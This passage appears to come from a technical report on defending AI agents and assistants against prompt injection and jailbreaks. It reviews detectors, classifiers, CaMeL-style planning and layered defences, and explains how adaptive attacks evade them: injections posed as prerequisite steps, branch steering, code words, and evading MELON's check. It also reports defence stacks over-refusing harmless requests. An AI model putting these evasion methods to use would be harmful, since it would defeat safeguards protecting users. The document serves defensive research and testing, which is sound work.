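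Shi and colleagues tried a similar defence in an email assistant. Their software inserted a warning token every eight characters in the sender's name, the subject line and the body, all of which an attacker could control. They found that this worked mainly by breaking the words of an injection into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to treat them as an instruction. The defence mostly preserved the quality of summaries, but the researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

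Another method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the real task last. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with several others on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the differences between methods matter more than the rates. The injection was a fake "important message" that included the names of the user and the model.

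| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 54.1% | 51.0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 82.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 68.8% | 28.9% |
| Tool filter | 66.0% | 61.2% | 6.5% |
| Small classifier trained to detect injections | 38.1% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o as a detector | 81.4% | 11.1% | 2.5% |
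| MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| MELON and repeating the request | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |

Markers and repetition add only a few tokens and did no harm to ordinary work, so there is little reason to leave them out. But neither is enough alone, and a short test can make them look better than they are. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers trying to extract embedded secrets from a model protected by repetition succeeded in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds.

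### Detectors and the arithmetic of rare attacks

A detector can check documents before the model reads them, or check the model's answers before anyone else reads them. The two detectors in the table stopped the agent whenever they found an injection, so it completed few tasks under attack. The small classifier also flagged 60 of the 97 harmless tasks, while GPT-4o flagged none.

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 documents in a million contain injections, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It will catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real. At one minute per alarm, staff will need about 167 hours to check them all.

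Catching every injection would add, on average, half an attack to the total. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alarms to be real, however, the detector could flag only about one harmless document in 105,000, and a small test cannot establish a rate that low. GPT-4o raised no false alarms on 97 tasks, but that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million harmless documents.

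The team can make false alarms less harmful by choosing a milder response than blocking. For example, when a detector flags an email, the software could let the assistant summarise it but require the user's approval for any action that follows. After a false alarm, the user then has to make an extra click but doesn't lose the message.

### Hidden checks

Known-answer detection uses a language model's vulnerability to prompt injections to detect them. The software gives a separate model an instruction such as "Repeat DGDSGHN once while ignoring the following text", followed by the document. Here DGDSGHN is a secret key, which even an attacker who knows about the check cannot know. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document probably contains an injection that interfered with the instruction.

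Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the check by making the detecting model easier to distract. Their training alternates between two steps:

1. With the detector fixed, a gradient search looks for injections that hijack the assistant's model but still let the detector repeat the key.
2. With the injections fixed, training adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat the key after an injection and succeeds after clean text.

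Training DataSentinel for three rounds took about three hours on one GPU, which would cost 90 cents to rent. In its developers' tests, it missed at most 7% of existing attacks, while ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21%. It wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts, a rate of about 1,400 false alarms per million. Each check took 1.6 seconds, which added about 10% to the processing time. A smaller detector took 0.7 seconds.

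DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker wants the model to do the user's own task but get it wrong. For example, a spammer can try to make a filter label a message as legitimate without adding any instruction. A false account number in an invoice would probably pass the check for the same reason.

MELON checks the agent's actions instead. At each step, the software runs the model a second time on the same outside data, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call probably came from the data and not from the user, so the software stops the agent. If the agent ignores an injection in the real run, the software lets it finish its task.

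The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it adds little delay because it can happen at the same time as the first. MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, but a user who wanted the to-do list done would think the product was broken.

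MELON also covers only half of the mail assistant's threat model, because it compares only tool calls and would not catch an assistant that gives the user false payment details. Of 66 attacks that evaded it, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In all these results, each check's developers chose the attacks it was tested against, and adaptive attackers have since defeated many published defences of this kind.

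### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of filters against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals.

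A language model used the constitution to write harmful and harmless prompts and answers. Other programs translated and reworded these and added known jailbreak techniques, and another model invented new attacks. The training data also included ordinary harmless text, to limit wrong refusals. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. It set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No report described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but only because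 a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a test on generated jailbreaks that used techniques left out of its training, it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The participants had not attacked this version, so their failure to break the prototype is not evidence that the later one is secure.

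Later attackers found two ways round classifiers that judge prompts and answers separately. They scattered a harmful question across harmless-looking text, such as pieces of a computer program, or had the model answer in code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

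One way to reduce computation was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every message and passes about 10% of traffic to a better classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because it only passes messages on. The final system replaces it with a probe that uses the protected model's activations and adds almost no computation. This system sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, then combines the two scores.

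The table counts serious jailbreaks, which answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
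| Probe and external classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The results show a clear reduction in computing cost, but they don't establish how the last three systems rank in robustness. At the rate found for the cascade, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce fewer than two serious jailbreaks, so finding only one may be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and much effort. The refusal rates are encouraging, since 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests and some of those will be correct. However, these classifiers cover a few narrow subjects that ordinary users seldom raise. A team that wants to block phishing emails can expect more wrong refusals, because phishing resembles ordinary business mail.

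### Limiting what the feature may do

Limits on an agent's actions reduce the harm from attacks that filters fail to recognise. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

The oldest approach is least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need permission to send it. The tool filter that Zhu and colleagues tested automates this by having the model choose the tools each request needs and blocking the rest. On GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate to 6.5%. On two other models, it blocked so many tools that the agent completed only 4% of tasks, so developers may do better to set permissions themselves.

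Least privilege cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, a prompt injection can make it send private data in a plausible message. The software can narrow the permission, for example by allowing mail only to addresses in the user's contacts.

For actions that are sometimes legitimate, the software can ask the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a set of limits on AgentDojo, with simulated human approval for the actions that required it, and still measured a loss of 8.6 percentage points in utility. Real users can also tire of approving requests, which simulated users do not. Confirmation helps only if the user can see what is wrong, so the screen should show facts that the model did not write, such as the recipient's full address. For a payment, ordinary code can compare the account number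 with the one the user paid last time. That check would help against frauds like the one Zenity demonstrated on Copilot.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces limits that depend on the user's request. It divides the work between two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) and other later papers describe. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send Priya the total from the latest invoice:

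1. The privileged model reads the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, extracts the total and sends it to Priya.
2. A special interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the total. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and copies the labels to anything computed from that value.
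5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and the program has no step that forwards mail. Untrusted data cannot add a tool call to the plan, a guarantee that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

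The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true, so an attacker who wrote the invoice can still make the quarantined model return a false total. If the plan branches, for example by paying invoices marked urgent and filing the rest, the attacker can also choose which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and finds that it remains possible even with additional defences.

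CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that policies are written correctly, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents. The survey warns that data can still leak through side channels (indirect signals, such as whether a program stopped early). CaMeL relies on its interpreter to track labels correctly, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat it as trusted.

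Connecting several protected agents can break the guarantee too. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request. An injection in the database therefore became a trusted instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

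### What CaMeL costs

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori's planning model can approve specific uses of untrusted data before it has read any. The table shows results with the model MiMo-v2.5.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
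| Randori | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without advance approvals | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

Most of the protection came from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but made nearly half of the otherwise achievable tasks fail, because many ordinary banking tasks use outside data to decide a payment. However, these attacks were prewritten, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on tasks whose plans already include the action they need, where the policies matter most.

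Advance approvals recovered some of the lost tasks at a small risk. With another model, GPT-5.2, two attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Designs of this kind cannot protect a user who tells the agent to follow a document that an attacker wrote.

Other tests also found substantial losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Two less strict systems each completed 59 but let through 4 and 24 attacks respectively. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial tasks, it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL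 is also slower, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, running it in a restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

A team building the mail assistant could adopt the fixed plan and write policies only for outgoing mail and payment details, the two routes in its threat model. Requests such as "do what the travel office asks" would still need a different arrangement, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email.

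### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For classifiers, the most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave this method a firm theoretical basis. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

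Suppose a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, get the same answer. The smoothed classifier then gives that answer for every input within a distance of

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The radius is an ℓ2 distance, like the ℓ2 limits on changes to pictures. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above the average. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

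The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between two classes is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the input. Moving the input by a distance *r* moves all its noisy copies by the same distance, so the share of copies on the original side falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). This share stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σ Φ⁻¹(*p*). The proof does not depend on how the classifier works inside, so the method applies to any network.

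The software has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, the lower bound on *p* at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 1.91, but each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the classifier. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it makes the input harder to recognise, so *p* tends to fall.

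Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, alters each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The limit of 8/255 common in adversarial training on small images allows each value to change by about 24 times as much.

The main obstacle in real products is that malware authors and spammers do not keep their changes within such a radius. Adding Gaussian noise to the bytes of a program or the letters of an email also usually produces nonsense. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify differently shaped regions, but the defender still has to find a region that matches what the attacker can do. A monotonic detector, whose score never falls when someone adds content,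 is a closer match for padding attacks on malware.

A certificate guarantees only that certain changes to the input will not change the classifier's answer, so a wrong answer can also be certified. A buyer should ask a vendor which changes the certificate covers, up to what size, and for what share of realistic inputs the classifier is both correct and certified.

### When layers fail together

Vendors often justify several layers of defence by multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks should get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input:

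*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

*P* is the share of attacks that both layers miss, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of the individual layers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. *P* equals *p*₁*p*₂ only when ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters alone and in combination on 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A list of 174 text patterns missed more on its own, 13.4%, but combined with one of the judges it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent layers.

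The list helped more because it fails for different reasons than the judges do. It misses actions that its writers did not anticipate, while the judges tend to misjudge the same difficult cases as each other. Improving one layer may therefore not improve the combined defence. Adding patterns for cloud services lowered the list's miss rate by a fifth but caught no action that had got past three judges. Nobody adapted the attacks to these filters, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write actions that match none of them.

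Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety. Pairing an external classifier with their probe worked better than pairing two external classifiers, whose scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Alotaibi and Ahmed found less variety in a stack of seven jailbreak defences, which depended mostly on a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. Under one attack method, that classifier reduced the ASR from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six defences had no measurable effect. Under a different method, it let through 19%.

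False alarms also accumulate, because any layer can block a harmless request. Seven independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests would block nearly 7% in total. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each layer separately.

Layers can also interfere with one another. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent protected by a stack of four defences against prompt injection could complete only 5% of its ordinary tasks. One layer reworded text that a second layer needed unchanged, and another removed the boundaries that marked untrusted data. Preserving this information raised the figure to 35%, but pairs of simple defences still did better than deeper stacks.

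The mail assistant would sensibly start with a hardened model and markers around untrusted text, then add code that checks recipients and account numbers. The code does not depend on the model's judgement, so an email that deceives the model does not automatically get past these checks. A second language model that looks for injections would probably add less, because the same wording may deceive it too. Before adding any layer, the team should test the complete assistant with and without it, on both attacks and ordinary mail, as Google does for new defences in Gmail.

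## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

One successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but a defence that survives many attacks may still fail against another. How much a test reveals therefore depends on the attacker, and many published tests have used attackers who did not adapt their attacks to the defence.

### The test procedure

A team can test a defence in six steps, shown here for the mail assistant:

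1. Fix the threat model before testing starts, including what counts as a successful attack.
2. Tell the testers everything about the defence, including the prompts, the filters, the code that checks payments and how the supplier trained the model.
3. Attack the whole product. Test emails should arrive through the mail server and pass through every layer, and an attack succeeds only if data leaves or the user sees the wrong account number.
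4. Use several methods of attack, including people, and count a case as broken if any method breaks it.
5. Set a budget in attempts, hours and money. It should be large enough that further attempts add few new successes.
6. Report the share of cases broken after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, together with how well the product does its ordinary work.

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker fully knows how a system is designed, because designs leak and attackers can experiment. A defence should therefore still work when the attacker knows everything about it except its passwords and random keys.

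Step 4 matters because averaging across attacks can understate how weak a defence is. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the cases. Their average success rate is 50%, but if they succeed on different halves, an attacker who tries both succeeds on every case.

Testing the mail assistant requires separate budgets for practice and for the attack itself, since an attacker can practise without limit on a separate account but can send the victim only 25 emails. Testers should search for effective injections on a practice account, then send the best ones to a fresh account containing different mail. If the team later changes the defence, the testers must be able to adapt their attacks again. On Gemini 2.5, for example, saved attacks mostly failed, while new searches often succeeded.

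### Classifier defences that hid the gradient

Researchers learned the value of adaptive tests from image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker, but changes to the picture that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

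One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of on/off switches. With ten switches, a value of 0.66 turns on the first six. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no switch, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction. Athalye and colleagues left the defence in place but treated each switch as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which was accurate enough to guide the attack. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone had a robust accuracy of 47% under the same limit on pixel changes.

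Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, so that a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over many random versions, an approach its developers had thought computationally impossible. A third kind of defence passed the picture through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. An attack that approximated those steps avoided this problem too.

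Only two defences kept the robustness their developers had claimed. One was Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training, and the other was a variant whose developers had claimed much less.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
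- An attacker who may change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the attack success rate (ASR).

Each sign means the attack is working badly, since an attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test for defences to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence with none of the signs may still be hiding its gradient.

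### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Even careful researchers can run the usual projected gradient descent (PGD) attack badly, because they must choose its step size and because it can stall when a classifier is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed both problems with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these also uses a loss that does not depend on how confident the classifier is. The third looks for the smallest change to an input that crosses the boundary between classes, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients.

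Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two of the models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

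An attack's measured strength can also depend on the software library that implements it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks under equal query budgets and scored each by how close it came to the best known results. One version of PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A tester should therefore run an attack on an undefended model first. If it does badly there, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

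Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable, so a test requires more effort and more judgement.

### Eight agent defences under white-box attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences for agents, including delimiters, repeating the user's request, rewording outside text, three detectors and fine-tuning on injections. The attacker knew each defence and could use the weights of both the agent and the detector.

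To beat a detector, the researchers searched for text that would both hijack the agent and make the detector label the message harmless. A trained detector that had caught 61% of ordinary injections caught 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. One detector flagged text that looked like gibberish, so against it they used a search that produces readable text.

The ASR ended above 50% for every defence on every agent tested. One agent had followed only 9% of the ordinary injections even without a defence, so its low starting rate was a poor predictor of how it would respond to an optimised attack. The test used small models and only 100 cases, and few outsiders have access to a product's weights, so it remained unclear whether larger commercial models would do better.

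### The Attacker Moves Second

A larger study soon suggested that most defences would not withstand an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

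The researchers used four families of attack: gradient attacks, models trained by reinforcement learning to attack, search guided by a language model, and human attackers. All four repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes text, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and tries again. The search also keeps a varied pool of candidates so that it does not narrow to one approach. The researchers used gradient attacks against only one defence.

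For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. The table shows the search results for eight of the 12 defences on tasks from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per case. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every test except that of Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | ASR, prewritten attack | ASR, search | Median attempts to succeed |
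|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Markers around untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Attacks using reinforcement learning broke the other four defences. They succeeded in every test against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and in 98% of tests against RPO, a protective prompt meant to stop jailbreaks. They also got past DataSentinel every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

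The attempts column shows that some defences barely slowed the search. Markers raised the median from 13 attempts to 14. PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Many of the successful injections described the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to take before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of that request. Other injections read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of real mail. An attacker who knew about MELON's second run could write an injection that took effect only during the user's real task. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

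Newer models were harder to break. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% with markers. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise these figures but did not test this. They also left out CaMeL and other designs that set the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because these designs rule out most of the chosen attacks. The study is therefore evidence against prompts, filters and the training methods of the time, but not against limits on what an agent may do.

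### Human attackers and automated search

More than 500 people competed in the study's contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, but nobody told them which defence, if any, the agent had.

People and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario and the program had one run at each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

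The contest's results are a good reason to include people in a test, but one hired expert may find no more than a program does. Much of the crowd's success probably came from its size and variety. A team that cannot run a contest can pay outsiders for each new attack they report, as Google does.

### Whether training needs live attacks

StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers all train the model itself, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues compare these methods with early image defences that trained on weak or precomputed attacks. They argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the developer optimised the attacks inside the training loop, against the model as it changed. Even then, they expect it to protect only against the kinds of attack used in the loop.

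Later results support much of this argument. SecPO trains models on attacks found by a live search, and the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against its Qwen model in only 8.8% of cases. One of that paper's researchers confirmed that Chen and colleagues had reproduced the attack correctly.

But the Qwen model learned from saved attacks made for the smaller Llama model. PIPETTE also used attacks collected in advance, and it still resisted new ones fairly well. R2D2 trained on attacks generated during training but failed against an adaptive jailbreak, probably because it trained mainly on one kind of suffix. The strength and variety of the training attacks therefore seem to matter more than when they are generated, though generating them during training is still a good way to get strong ones.

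In the contest against the older defences, people found successful attacks that the automated search had missed. Chen and colleagues tested the newer defences only with automated attacks, so the 8.8% should be read as a minimum. A contest against the same model would be a valuable next test.

### Repeated attempts and learning

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, is a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker wrote a support ticket to try to get a referral code into the assistant's reply. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read earlier replies, while the defending model started each round with no memory of previous ones.

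| Defending model | ASR, first round | ASR@15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt per case would have made all three models look almost perfect. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so the last column does not show their maximum.

The attackers gained from learning as well as from having more chances. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of them never succeeded. In another test, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could remember the earlier rounds. An assistant that treats every email as a new conversation loses that advantage.

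Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that the overall rates did not show. When the attacker tried to get a password left over from an earlier user's session, Opus revealed it in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. When the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, Gemini complied in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Someone choosing between suppliers needs results for tasks like their own, because the model with the better average may do worse on those tasks.

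Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other two models. Testers should therefore run each attack several times before deciding that it fails. Passing a set of attacks written for someone else's model is only weak evidence that a vendor's defence works.

### What the number of attempts can prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

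1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A vendor who reports a 1% single-attempt ASR may thus be describing a product that a patient attacker will probably break. The formula is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts do better than it predicts. If some cases are easy and others impossible, the formula predicts too many successes, because repeated attempts soon stop helping. A measured ASR@*k* is better than one calculated from a single-attempt rate.

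Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the usual 95% upper confidence limit is about 3%. In general, if all *n* attempts fail, the limit is about 3/*n*. It takes about 300 failed attempts to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

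A defence that stopped all 100 attempts could still fail 3% of the time, and an attacker with 100 more attempts would then succeed about 95% of the time. For the mail assistant, suppose the team wants to claim that an attacker who sends 25 emails has less than a 5% chance of success. The success rate per email must then be below about 0.2%, and the team would need nearly 1,500 attempts without a success to support that claim.

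These attempts must cover different situations. Attempts on the same case are not independent, because they share the same user request, mailbox and goal, so making 800 attempts on each of 80 cases gives a sample size of 80 for ASR@800, not 64,000. If the attacker failed in all 80, up to 3.7% of similar cases could still be vulnerable at that budget. A more precise estimate requires more cases, since adding attempts per case makes the attacker stronger without enlarging the sample.

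### When the judge is wrong

Testing a defence requires a way to judge whether each attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark in which every injected instruction has a telltale word that should appear only if the model obeys. Simple word matching counted "indicate" as a match for "cat". They read 1,024 outputs themselves and found that word matching had reported 67 false successes.

They replaced it with nine verdicts, three from each of three language models, and counted a success only if all nine agreed. This rule made no errors on the same outputs. Checking it against human reading was essential, because requiring agreement could easily have missed real successes.

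Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts, even if the attacker never succeeds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in jailbreak tests, where some popular attacks generate many responses and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful, so they tend to select the judge's mistakes. Compared with human labels, four common judges did little better than chance on average, but another automatic judge had already marked every response in that comparison as a successful attack. The judges would look better on a sample that included plain refusals.

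Judges can also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge reports. Three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. For single attempts, a team can correct the ASR with both figures:

true ASR = reported ASR × precision / recall

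Suppose 40% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3. The measured ASR will be about 13%. Correcting only for precision, as both papers recommend, gives 12%, which slightly increases the error. Correcting for recall as well gives the true 40%. The team has to measure the judge's precision and recall on its own product's outputs, because a judge that works well on one model's style may do badly on another's.

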